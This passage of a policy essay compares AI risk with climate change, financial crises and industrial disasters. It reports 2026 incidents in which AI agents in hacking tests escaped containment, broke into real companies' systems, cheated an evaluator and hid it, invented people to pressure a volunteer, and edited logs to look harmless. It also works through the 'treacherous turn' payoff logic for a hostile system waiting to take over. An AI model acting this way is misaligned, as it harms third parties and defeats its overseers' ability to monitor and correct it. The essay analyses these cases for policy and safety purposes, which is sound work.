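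But Weitzman derived the fat tail from the limits of the data on a physical quantity, temperature, and researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent quantity for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) names a lack of detailed threat models and of estimates of uncertainty as key gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Whether an economist finds that extreme outcomes dominate AI risk therefore depends on whether they assume a fat or a thin tail, not on evidence about AI.

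The dismal theorem isn't needed if the feared outcome is extinction. Extinction is a very large but finite loss if we count only people now alive, so Jones could multiply it by a probability as usual. His result depended heavily on that probability.

Caution about AI also carries a small chance of extreme harm. For example, a delayed system might have helped to stop a terrible pandemic. Anyone whose case for slowing down rests mainly on unlikely disasters should also consider the ones that slowing down could cause.

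Weitzman's argument is a good answer to anyone who treats "unlikely" as "negligible", but it gives little guidance on how much to spend. The researcher in *Resources* admits not knowing how likely the catastrophic scenarios are, and argues that even a small chance calls for guardrails. This is reasonable for modest measures, such as reviewing models before release, but justifying a long halt to AI development would require a better estimate of the probability.

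### How the climate panel grades its findings

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its authors assess published studies and do no new research for its reports. For a key finding, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a confidence level, from very low to very high. Where they can also estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

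In 2021, for instance, the IPCC judged it "very likely" that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming. That term allows up to a 10% chance that warming would fall outside the range, the possibility that worried Weitzman. Fixed terms also let readers follow how the panel's confidence changes over time. In 2001 the panel called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it called this "very likely". By 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

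When scientists say they have "low confidence" that a catastrophe will happen, they are describing the evidence, and the catastrophe may still be quite probable. People can easily take the phrase as reassurance.

Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. The process is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes it hard for those governments to disown the findings later.

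### Two scientific bodies for AI

People often compare the UN's new AI panel with the IPCC (United Nations University, 2025). Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the slightly older *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2024 interim edition recorded disagreement about extreme risks (Computer Weekly, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*). Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate leaders.

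Both bodies kept the IPCC's principle of informing policy without prescribing it, but they dropped line-by-line approval. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers to the safety report, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. The UN panel's members also control their text. Both bodies work much faster than the IPCC, whose cycles take five to seven years. The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. It can also issue short briefs on urgent questions. Its mandate excludes military AI, and therefore much of the rivalry that worries nuclear strategists.

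The preliminary report has no graded scale of confidence. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell whether all 40 members support a particular sentence or only 30 do.

The safety report of February 2026 found that capabilities relevant to a loss of control had improved in tests. Some models could tell testing from real use, and some had learned to hide plans to cheat. The report still found too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. In July the UN panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

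In September the panel published a brief on the summer's incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system with a misaligned aim, enough skill to act on it and surroundings that don't stop it. He said all three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

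The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reports that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The panel rightly doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They are right that better security might have prevented the break-in. But this doesn't rule out misalignment, since bad training can itself lead an agent to pursue an aim its developer never intended. The panel also said that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It discussed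 liability too, but warned that courts would struggle to establish causation, define reasonable care and deal with losses too large for one firm to cover.

Panel members differ in emphasis too. Joëlle Barral, also a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (New Vision, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). At the same event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risk from what they can reasonably infer, a category on which experts still disagree (Chen, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ["UN experts reject AI doomsday talk"], 2026).

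The IPCC's confidence scale would show how strongly the evidence supports different claims about AI risk. A panel using it could probably assign high confidence to the claim that agents sometimes break their instructions. It would assign much lower confidence to the claim that more capable agents would escape control permanently, because the evidence is indirect and experts disagree. For now, a report can present both claims in the same paragraph without labelling this difference in confidence.

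### Lock-in, precaution and patience

Climate policy also offers some practical experience with what engineers and economists call lock-in. A coal plant can run for 40 years, and its owners and workers have reason to defend it for all that time. Something similar could happen once hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI agents, because switching off a faulty system would then be very disruptive even if it were technically simple. Rules are easier to introduce before that dependence develops.

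The 1992 climate treaty also offers a lesson in precaution. Governments agreed that they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The UN panel describes the same problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for the evidence they want may get it too late to use it.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* mainly recommends patience. Between the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, campaigners and researchers built organisations that understood policy and that politicians trusted. When the United States was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy in 2022, those organisations could supply well-designed provisions. The essay advises people worried about AI to start building such organisations before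 they agree on a detailed programme.

This is sound advice about organisations, but the essay's timetable now looks too slow. It predicted that AI's disruption over the next few years would resemble problems society already knew how to handle, and that the most serious risks would come later. Three years on, AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. The 36 years between the first climate conference and the Paris Agreement may be far longer than we have to prepare for AI. The essay did predict that AI would move faster than climate change, possibly much faster, but someone who hears only the comparison may assume there are decades to spare.

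The comparison may also bring partisan disagreement about climate change into the debate about AI. In the United States, Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to regard climate change as a major threat, and somebody who distrusts climate warnings might dismiss warnings about AI for the same reason. This effect is plausible but not established. Still, it gives advocates who need support from both parties a reason to choose another example.

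## Finance: failures that spread through connected firms

A bank can fail over a weekend and cause other banks to fail, whereas climate damage builds up over decades. Economists use the term systemic risk for the danger that a failure in one part of a connected system will bring down much of the rest. People who discuss AI use the idea to make two claims, often without distinguishing them. One is that AI endangers the financial system, for example by helping criminals break into banks. The other is that financial crises are a good model for AI failure in general, including in hospitals and power grids.

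Evidence that AI makes bank runs faster would do little to show that AI failures outside finance would resemble bank runs. Most of the careful research is about AI in finance, but proposals to regulate AI companies like banks depend on the wider comparison between AI and finance.

### How a small loss becomes a crisis

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years. If enough customers want their money at once, even a sound bank runs out of cash, so customers who fear a run have a reason to withdraw their own money. A bank in trouble may also fail to repay other banks, whose customers then start to worry, a process called contagion.

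Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, makes losses spread faster. Suppose a bank owns assets worth 100 and borrowed 95 to buy them. If the assets lose 2% of their value, the bank's own money falls from 5 to 3. To get back to its old ratio of 20 in assets for every 1 of its own money, it must sell 38 of its remaining 98 in assets, leaving 60. Those sales push prices down for every other bank that holds the same assets.

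People pull out of a firm sooner when they can't see what it has committed to. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American insurer AIG in 2008. Even firms that had contracts with AIG could not see most of its other commitments, and they rushed to close their positions when it got into difficulty.

The prospect of a rescue encourages firms to take risks, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose a bank's owners have $5 million at stake, and the bank can make a bet that gains $10 million or loses $20 million with equal probability. On average the bet loses $5 million. But the owners can't lose more than their $5 million, so they gain $2.5 million on average, and creditors or taxpayers cover the rest of any loss. Shareholders in an AI company have the same limited liability, even if no government promises to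 bail them out.

### Ten firms and one model

Of the ways failures spread in finance, common exposure, in which many firms depend on the same thing, applies most directly to AI. Suppose ten firms each use an AI model with a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. The firms could use ten models that fail independently, or all share one.

| In a given year | Ten independent models | One shared model |
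|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No firm fails | 60% | 95% |
| Three or more fail | 1.2% | 5% |
| All ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

A supervisor who examined the firms one at a time would find the same 5% risk everywhere. In most years, the shared model would look safer. Separate models can still fail from a common cause, as a reactor's generators can. If all ten rely on a component with a 0.5% chance of failing each year, they will fail together about once in 200 years.

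In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair each one by hand. The outage cost about $5.4 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026). AI could cause similar failures because thousands of companies use models from a handful of providers. A misaligned model would be worse than a faulty update, because all its copies would have the same weights and so the same hidden aim, and they could behave well until the same signal led them all to act on it.

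The usual remedy in finance is diversity, but it helps only when society can survive a single failure. If each model has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten independent models fails is 40%, compared with 5% if everyone shares one model. Ten different systems would therefore be more dangerous than one if a single escaped system were enough to cause a permanent loss of control.

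### A model of faster runs

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to study what AI does to financial panics. After a shock, each trader must either run, by selling and withdrawing funding, or stay. The model assumes that:

- A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches θ, the system's resilience. If θ is 0.4, the system survives as long as fewer than 40% run.
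- Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. Running pays nothing and costs nothing.
- Each trader has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ and can't see what the others will do.
- A share µ of the traders are AI systems, which always get out when they try. Humans get out with probability p.

If everyone is equally fast, an undecided trader treats every share of traders running, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share is below θ is therefore θ, and staying pays bθ − c on average. This average is zero at θ = c/b, and traders run when θ is below that threshold. If c is half of b, a system that could survive 45% of traders leaving will still collapse, because each trader expects too many others to leave.

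With slower humans in the market, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ].

The expression in square brackets is the share of traders who would get out if everybody tried. If c/b stays at 0.5 and humans succeed 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.30 with no AI traders, 0.40 when half are AI and 0.50 when all are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 is therefore safe when all the traders are human, because some are too slow to get out, but it collapses when half are AI.

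In the model, AI also gives traders more precise information, which leaves the threshold unchanged but means that either almost nobody runs or almost everybody does. When traders' AI systems use shared data and similar methods, the same conditions can lead to either calm or panic, depending on what the traders expect of one another. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably smooth out daily price movements but make rare crises more severe, and that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

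The model shows the direction of these effects but not their size, because nobody has measured µ or p for a real market. It also shows that serious collective harm doesn't require misaligned AI. Each trading system does exactly what its owner wants, so aligning them more closely with their owners would not prevent the run.

Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a "wrong-way risk" that applies well beyond banking. People come to trust AI because it performs well on routine tasks, and then give it more important ones. But crises are rare (about one in 43 years, according to Danielsson's *AI and financial stability*, 2025), and each differs from the last. A system trained on past data therefore has the least relevant data for crises, when its decisions matter most.

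### What financial authorities fear

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They assessed how 11 existing features of AI affect five sources of systemic risk: mismatches between short-term debts and long-term assets, common exposure, interconnection, a lack of substitutes, and leverage. The difficulty of monitoring AI worsens all five. Concentration among providers and the uniformity of models each worsen four. They listed loss of control separately as a "potential" feature that would worsen every source except leverage. They didn't measure how strongly each feature affects each source.

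Cecchetti and colleagues judged that existing financial rules would probably be enough with some adjustments, such as higher capital requirements to cover cyberattacks. They based this on developments up to autumn 2025 and warned that larger changes in AI might require an entirely new approach. They noted that the EU's financial authorities have no power over AI developers, which are not financial firms and are mostly based outside the EU.

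By the following summer, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB (2026) summarised his most immediate concern as the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported that Bailey told firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. He also said that many countries lack safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models, and asked governments to make these a priority.

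The letter also raises a separate concern about AI as an investment. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Bailey was concerned about high valuations, investors' growing use of borrowed money, and the stakes that AI companies and cloud providers hold in one another. A fall in AI share prices could spread through these links even if every model behaved as intended. The section on cyber risk is therefore the relevant one to cite as a warning about misaligned AI, though Bailey's concern there covers criminals using AI as well as AI acting on its own.

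### Safeguards borrowed from banking

In a **stress test**, a bank supervisor assumes a deep recession, estimates each bank's losses and checks whether it would still have enough capital. A similar test of dependence on AI would be fairly easy. A hospital could switch off its main model for a day and see which services continue. Testing whether the model itself would turn against its users is much harder, because some models can tell a test from real use and could behave differently in each, a problem supervisors don't face when they test mortgages.

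Finance has a wealth of data on past crises while AI has none, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* argues, but Danielsson's count suggests that this advantage is smaller than it sounds. Speed may be a more important difference. Banking rules require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, partly to give governments time to coordinate. The INSEAD article suggests that a serious AI crisis would call for a response within one day.

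**Capital buffers.** Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, and a larger part when the loans are riskier. For an AI version of this rule, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes measuring a model's risk by multiplying its training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and reach. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10²⁵. Higher scores would trigger more testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment. The rules would cover models that companies use internally.

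The formula has two weaknesses. First, it measures autonomy and reach against the leading systems of the day, so if all of them became twice as autonomous, those two factors would stay the same. Mehta's additional triggers, such as tests for dangerous abilities, might catch some of that increase. Second, a model, unlike a bank loan, might try to make itself riskier by escaping, which would increase its reach. A sealed model scores close to zero until it gets out, which is partly why Mehta sets a minimum value for reach.

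A former trader proposes in *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that AI companies set aside actual money, from 1–3% of their revenue from a narrow, formally verified model to 20–35% or more from a powerful one that nobody can verify. A commenter objected that people worried about misalignment mainly fear extinction, not financial loss, and the trader agreed that non-financial harms matter more. At the 35% rate, a company with $10 billion in revenue would hold at most $3.5 billion, roughly a ten-thousandth of the $34 trillion that Jones's figures imply for a 1% risk to all Americans. Such a reserve could still discourage risky models by making them expensive, as a carbon tax does with emissions.

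**Designation.** Regulators apply stricter rules to banks whose failure would threaten the whole system. Mehta wants a similar category for AI companies, based on their capabilities, their compute and how many other services depend on them. Governments would need to map that dependence, because size alone can be a poor guide to how far a failure would spread. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, was below the size threshold for the strictest American supervision when it collapsed in 2023. Designated banks must also plan for their own orderly closure. An AI company would have to specify who would take custody of its model weights and who would keep essential services running. One risk of designation is that customers and investors may take it as a promise of rescue.

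The consultancy Eurasia Group has proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project wants a G20 forum that agrees on standards for national regulators to apply. Neither would need a treaty. But the FSB works because its members already have power over their own banks, and an international AI board would have nobody to coordinate in countries without an AI regulator.

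In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering filling that gap with an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal (2026). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under government supervision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that the new body's board should have an independent majority, that the body should examine models before companies use them even internally, and that the government should be able to impose rules if the industry fails to write them. Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory.

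### Who would be the lender of last resort?

A central bank can stop a run by lending to a sound bank that is short of cash. Because it creates the money it lends, it can promise to cover every withdrawal, and most depositors stop withdrawing once they believe the promise. Danielsson and Uthemann propose automatic lending for crises that move too fast for a committee to respond. If it is known that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, AI traders have no incentive to adopt strategies that pay only if prices fall further.

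This is a large part of why financial crises end. The 2008 crisis cost millions of people their jobs and brought much stricter bank regulation, but credit eventually flowed again. Even the worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite banks' data and recovery takes years, is a bounded harm unless other failures compound it.

For AI, the nearest equivalent depends on what has run short. If a widely used model fails or its developer has to withdraw it, working AI runs short. A government could keep a reserve of older, well-understood models, with chips to run them and staff who can do the essential work without AI. The government would have to pay for capacity that usually sits idle, and the reserve could create moral hazard by making hospitals and banks more willing to depend on a single provider.

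Stock exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Danielsson doubts that authorities could switch off AI as simply, because other systems may depend on it, several AI systems may be interacting across different firms, and an AI system might anticipate an attempt to shut it down.

In a financial panic, a central bank can create the money that firms are short of, and it can't run out of its own currency. Central banks still controlled the money in 2008, so they could invent new lending schemes in the middle of the crisis. If people have lost control of AI systems, no institution can create more control on demand. An emergency agency for AI would also depend on computers, networks and perhaps models that the failure had already reached.

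## Whether a smaller disaster would come first and be heeded

Central banks could improvise in 2008 partly because they had learned what to do from earlier panics. Many people expect AI to become safer in the same way, through warning incidents, which are limited accidents that reveal a larger danger while developers and governments still have time to correct the faults. If AI failures range from minor to catastrophic, people can learn from the minor ones. But if the first serious failure is a permanent loss of control, developers would have to prevent it without ever having seen one.

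### Small failures usually outnumber large ones

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Later researchers disputed his data and exact ratios, but small failures do outnumber large ones in most industries. Reactor engineers rely on this pattern when they estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of ordinary parts.

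Suppose accidents that kill at least 1,000 people are ten times rarer than those that kill at least 100, and accidents that kill at least 10,000 are ten times rarer still. Then one in 100 of the accidents that kill at least 100 people kills at least 10,000, so there is a 99% chance that the first one kills fewer than that. If each step only halves the frequency, the chance is 75%.

A small accident helps prevent a large one only if they share a cause. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort in the plant's low injury rate. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls, which have little to do with why refineries explode. A chatbot's factual errors are similarly poor evidence about whether a more capable model would resist shutdown.

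Small AI failures are common. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had reached entry 1633 by summer 2026. Developers learn from some of these failures. In July, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing tests had missed. The company noticed because only a limited group used the model, under monitoring. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access.

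### A hostile system has reason to wait

A capable AI system with hostile aims might choose when to misbehave, unlike a faulty valve. If it misbehaves while people can still retrain it or shut it down, it loses its chance to achieve those aims, so it has a reason to wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this argument in 2014 under the name "treacherous turn".

Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, being caught and retrained at 0, and continuing its work at 20. An attempt is worthwhile to the system only if the chance of success is above 20%. While the chance is 5%, the system will behave well, and its developers will see no difference between it and a system with good aims. Any small failures they see will come from faults other than its aim of takeover.

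The same arithmetic can favour an early attempt. If the system expects its developer to replace it within months, as developers do, continuing its work may be worth only 2, and a 5% chance of success is then enough to justify an attempt. A weak system might therefore act too soon and expose itself, unless it expected its successors to share its aims. Waiting also requires good judgement from every copy. If a million sessions each carry a one-in-100,000 chance of a premature attempt, there will be about ten attempts, though people would still have to notice them.

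| | If failures come in all sizes | If a hostile system waits |
|---|---|---|
| Early record | Many small failures, few large ones | Many small failures, from systems too weak or careless to wait |
| As models improve | The worst failures grow gradually | Visible misconduct declines, then a decisive failure comes suddenly |
| After developers fix a fault | It becomes rarer everywhere | It becomes rarer where the system expects people to be watching |
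| Most useful evidence | Incident reports | Behaviour when a model believes itself unobserved, and its internal activity |

The two arguments predict much the same record until late, so a long list of minor incidents can't decide between them. A falling rate of misconduct can't either, because it could reflect better aims or better concealment. But the argument that a system would wait applies only to a system that has stable hostile aims and plans to achieve them. A merely reckless system will fail in the open, and its developers can learn from the failure.

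### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

A small failure can precede a disaster without preventing it. In 1975 some of the fuel melted in a reactor near Leningrad that had the same general design as Chernobyl's. In 1983 tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut such a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. Soviet authorities did not correct the rods in time or make the danger clear to Chernobyl's operators. On 26 April 1986 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a badly run test, and the reactor exploded.

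The large disaster, at Chernobyl in 1986, did bring action. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted two conventions through the IAEA, one requiring countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders and the other arranging emergency help. A third convention, in 1994, set general safety duties for nuclear power stations but relied on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties.

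According to Chatham House, a British think tank, Cold War tensions had blocked binding agreements of this kind. It credits the change partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to a cross-border threat to life that nobody could ignore.

### The Chatham House study of three crises

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that foresight alone rarely produces lasting international rules. They think binding limits on AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States and China each put national advantage first and international bodies can't enforce anything. A crisis could briefly change that. They don't wish for one, but they want governments to prepare for it. They examined three earlier crises through documents and interviews.

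The 2008 financial crisis produced the most extensive reforms. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to make loans, issue guarantees and rescue financial institutions. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum, agreed on the Basel III capital rules and introduced a scoring system that automatically subjects the most important banks to stricter supervision. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

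In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of England's National Health Service trusts and cost the service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped its spread by buying a web domain. Britain later centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body had the authority or a prepared plan.

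**Covid-19** killed far more people than either, yet it led to few lasting mechanisms for dealing with similar threats. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and countries largely set their own policies. The pandemic agreement that governments adopted afterwards leaves key commitments, such as sharing vaccines fairly, vague or non-binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response in 2008 succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

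1. The harm hit all the major powers in much the same way.
2. Capable institutions already existed.
3. Experts understood the cause and could agree on it.
4. Somebody had the authority to act quickly.

Covid-19 also hurt every major power, but it didn't meet the other conditions. Governments argued about where the virus came from, and expertise became partisan. The WHO was already weak when the pandemic began. Countries competed for vaccines and blamed one another, so the harm didn't give them a shared interest in acting.

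The four conditions are plausible, but they come from the same few cases they are meant to explain. With only one clear success, nobody can tell which of the four mattered. Chernobyl is a useful check because the harm was very uneven and Soviet officials at first hid the accident, yet governments agreed on two conventions within five months. As in 2008, an institution was ready to handle the problem. That condition therefore has the best support, and Wilkinson and colleagues stress it most.

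It is debatable whether even the 2008 financial crisis was a successful warning. The World Economic Forum's *The 2008 crisis will be remembered as a watershed moment* (2018) denied that it had been an effective wake-up call and warned that leaders' failure to learn from it could lead to many more crises. Even extensive reforms can fail to address the next danger.

### The incidents of 2026

AI companies test their models' hacking skills by hiding a piece of information on a practice network and telling the models to break in and find it. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the tests as simulations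 without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In August the company found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports Meta's disclosure that a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Google has also confirmed that its Gemini models entered real companies' systems during tests.

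The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

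OpenAI paused some of its work twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its isolated computing environments and extend its monitoring, which now takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored.

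On 20 September a research model found a gap in the new defences and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

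### What changed afterwards

The companies changed their testing practices quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and new rules for outside testers. Testers should now confirm that each task has a solution, since an impossible one encourages a model to look elsewhere. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which could be false. AISI no longer grants internet access by default in its hacking tests. After the September escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run with more alignment work, according to TechSpot.

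These repairs fit the learning argument, but they depended on someone noticing and reporting the failures. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. The 1986 convention is meant to prevent this kind of delay. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

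OpenAI then introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). An Advisor Perspectives editorial, *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026), suggests that Congress consider requiring confidential reports of serious incidents.

Competition changed much less. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or paused some work, but neither was stopping. Both companies say they want the whole industry to slow down together, and many of their staff signed a letter calling for this. Anthropic wants a lawful mechanism that outsiders can verify, which no company can create alone. According to TechSpot, the executives' calls to slow down have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI has asked governments to impose safety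 and security requirements, citing its own incidents (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*), but most of the measures companies took in 2026 were voluntary.

### Engineering failures or warnings?

Many security specialists see ordinary negligence in these events. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but one common failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that security practices three decades old still determine the outcome.

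Others see AI incidents as warnings. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the Hugging Face break-in the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of ability. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, all of which could lose billions because of it. He reasons that if they still can't get rid of it, the problem is probably hard. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) had made the same argument in February about chatbots that produced sexualised images or worsened users' delusions.

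Anthropic moved from the first view towards the second. In July it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in its record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

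In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate may not be progress, because the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

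Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 real training tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Experiments like this let researchers study a dangerous failure at a small scale without waiting for an accident.

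The two readings are compatible. Poor containment explains how the models reached real companies, and misalignment helps explain why they carried on. Better containment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company says, but a model that behaves well only when contained isn't safe to release. The incidents are good evidence of recklessness but much weaker evidence of hidden hostile aims. In the four incidents from its own tests, Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued anything beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did edit its earlier activity to look harmless, though apparently to finish its task.

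None of this counts strongly against the argument that a hostile system would wait, because such a system would not have produced these incidents.

The disagreement also affects whether governments act. The events of summer 2026 were a weak trigger for international rules by the conditions Wilkinson and colleagues set out. The known damage fell on a few organisations, experts disagreed about the cause, and the companies mostly decided for themselves how to respond. The closest precedent is WannaCry, which led to technical repairs and national reforms but few international ones.

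A larger incident might meet more of the conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis and setting up private channels between rival governments, so that an agreement could follow quickly. They include losing control of an AI system among the crises that could make an agreement possible, but it could do so only if people regained control afterwards.

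## Whether AI could overpower people: species, conquest and ordinary technology

People who expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe think the main weakness of the comparisons discussed so far is that viruses, warheads, carbon dioxide and bank runs do not plan, while a capable misaligned system might foresee countermeasures and work around them. They therefore look for precedents in which one side outwitted the other, mostly humanity's dominance over other apes and conquests by small forces with better weapons and knowledge than the societies they attacked. Their opponents compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but slowly and under human control.

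### Humans and other apes

Chimpanzees are stronger than people of the same weight. Yet there are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do with their forests. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the usual summary, that chimpanzees ought to be wary of people, and people ought to be wary of creating successors more capable than themselves. The reasoning is that people control chimpanzees' surroundings because people are more intelligent, so an AI system that was more intelligent than people by a similar margin would control ours. Humanity's future would then depend on that system's aims.

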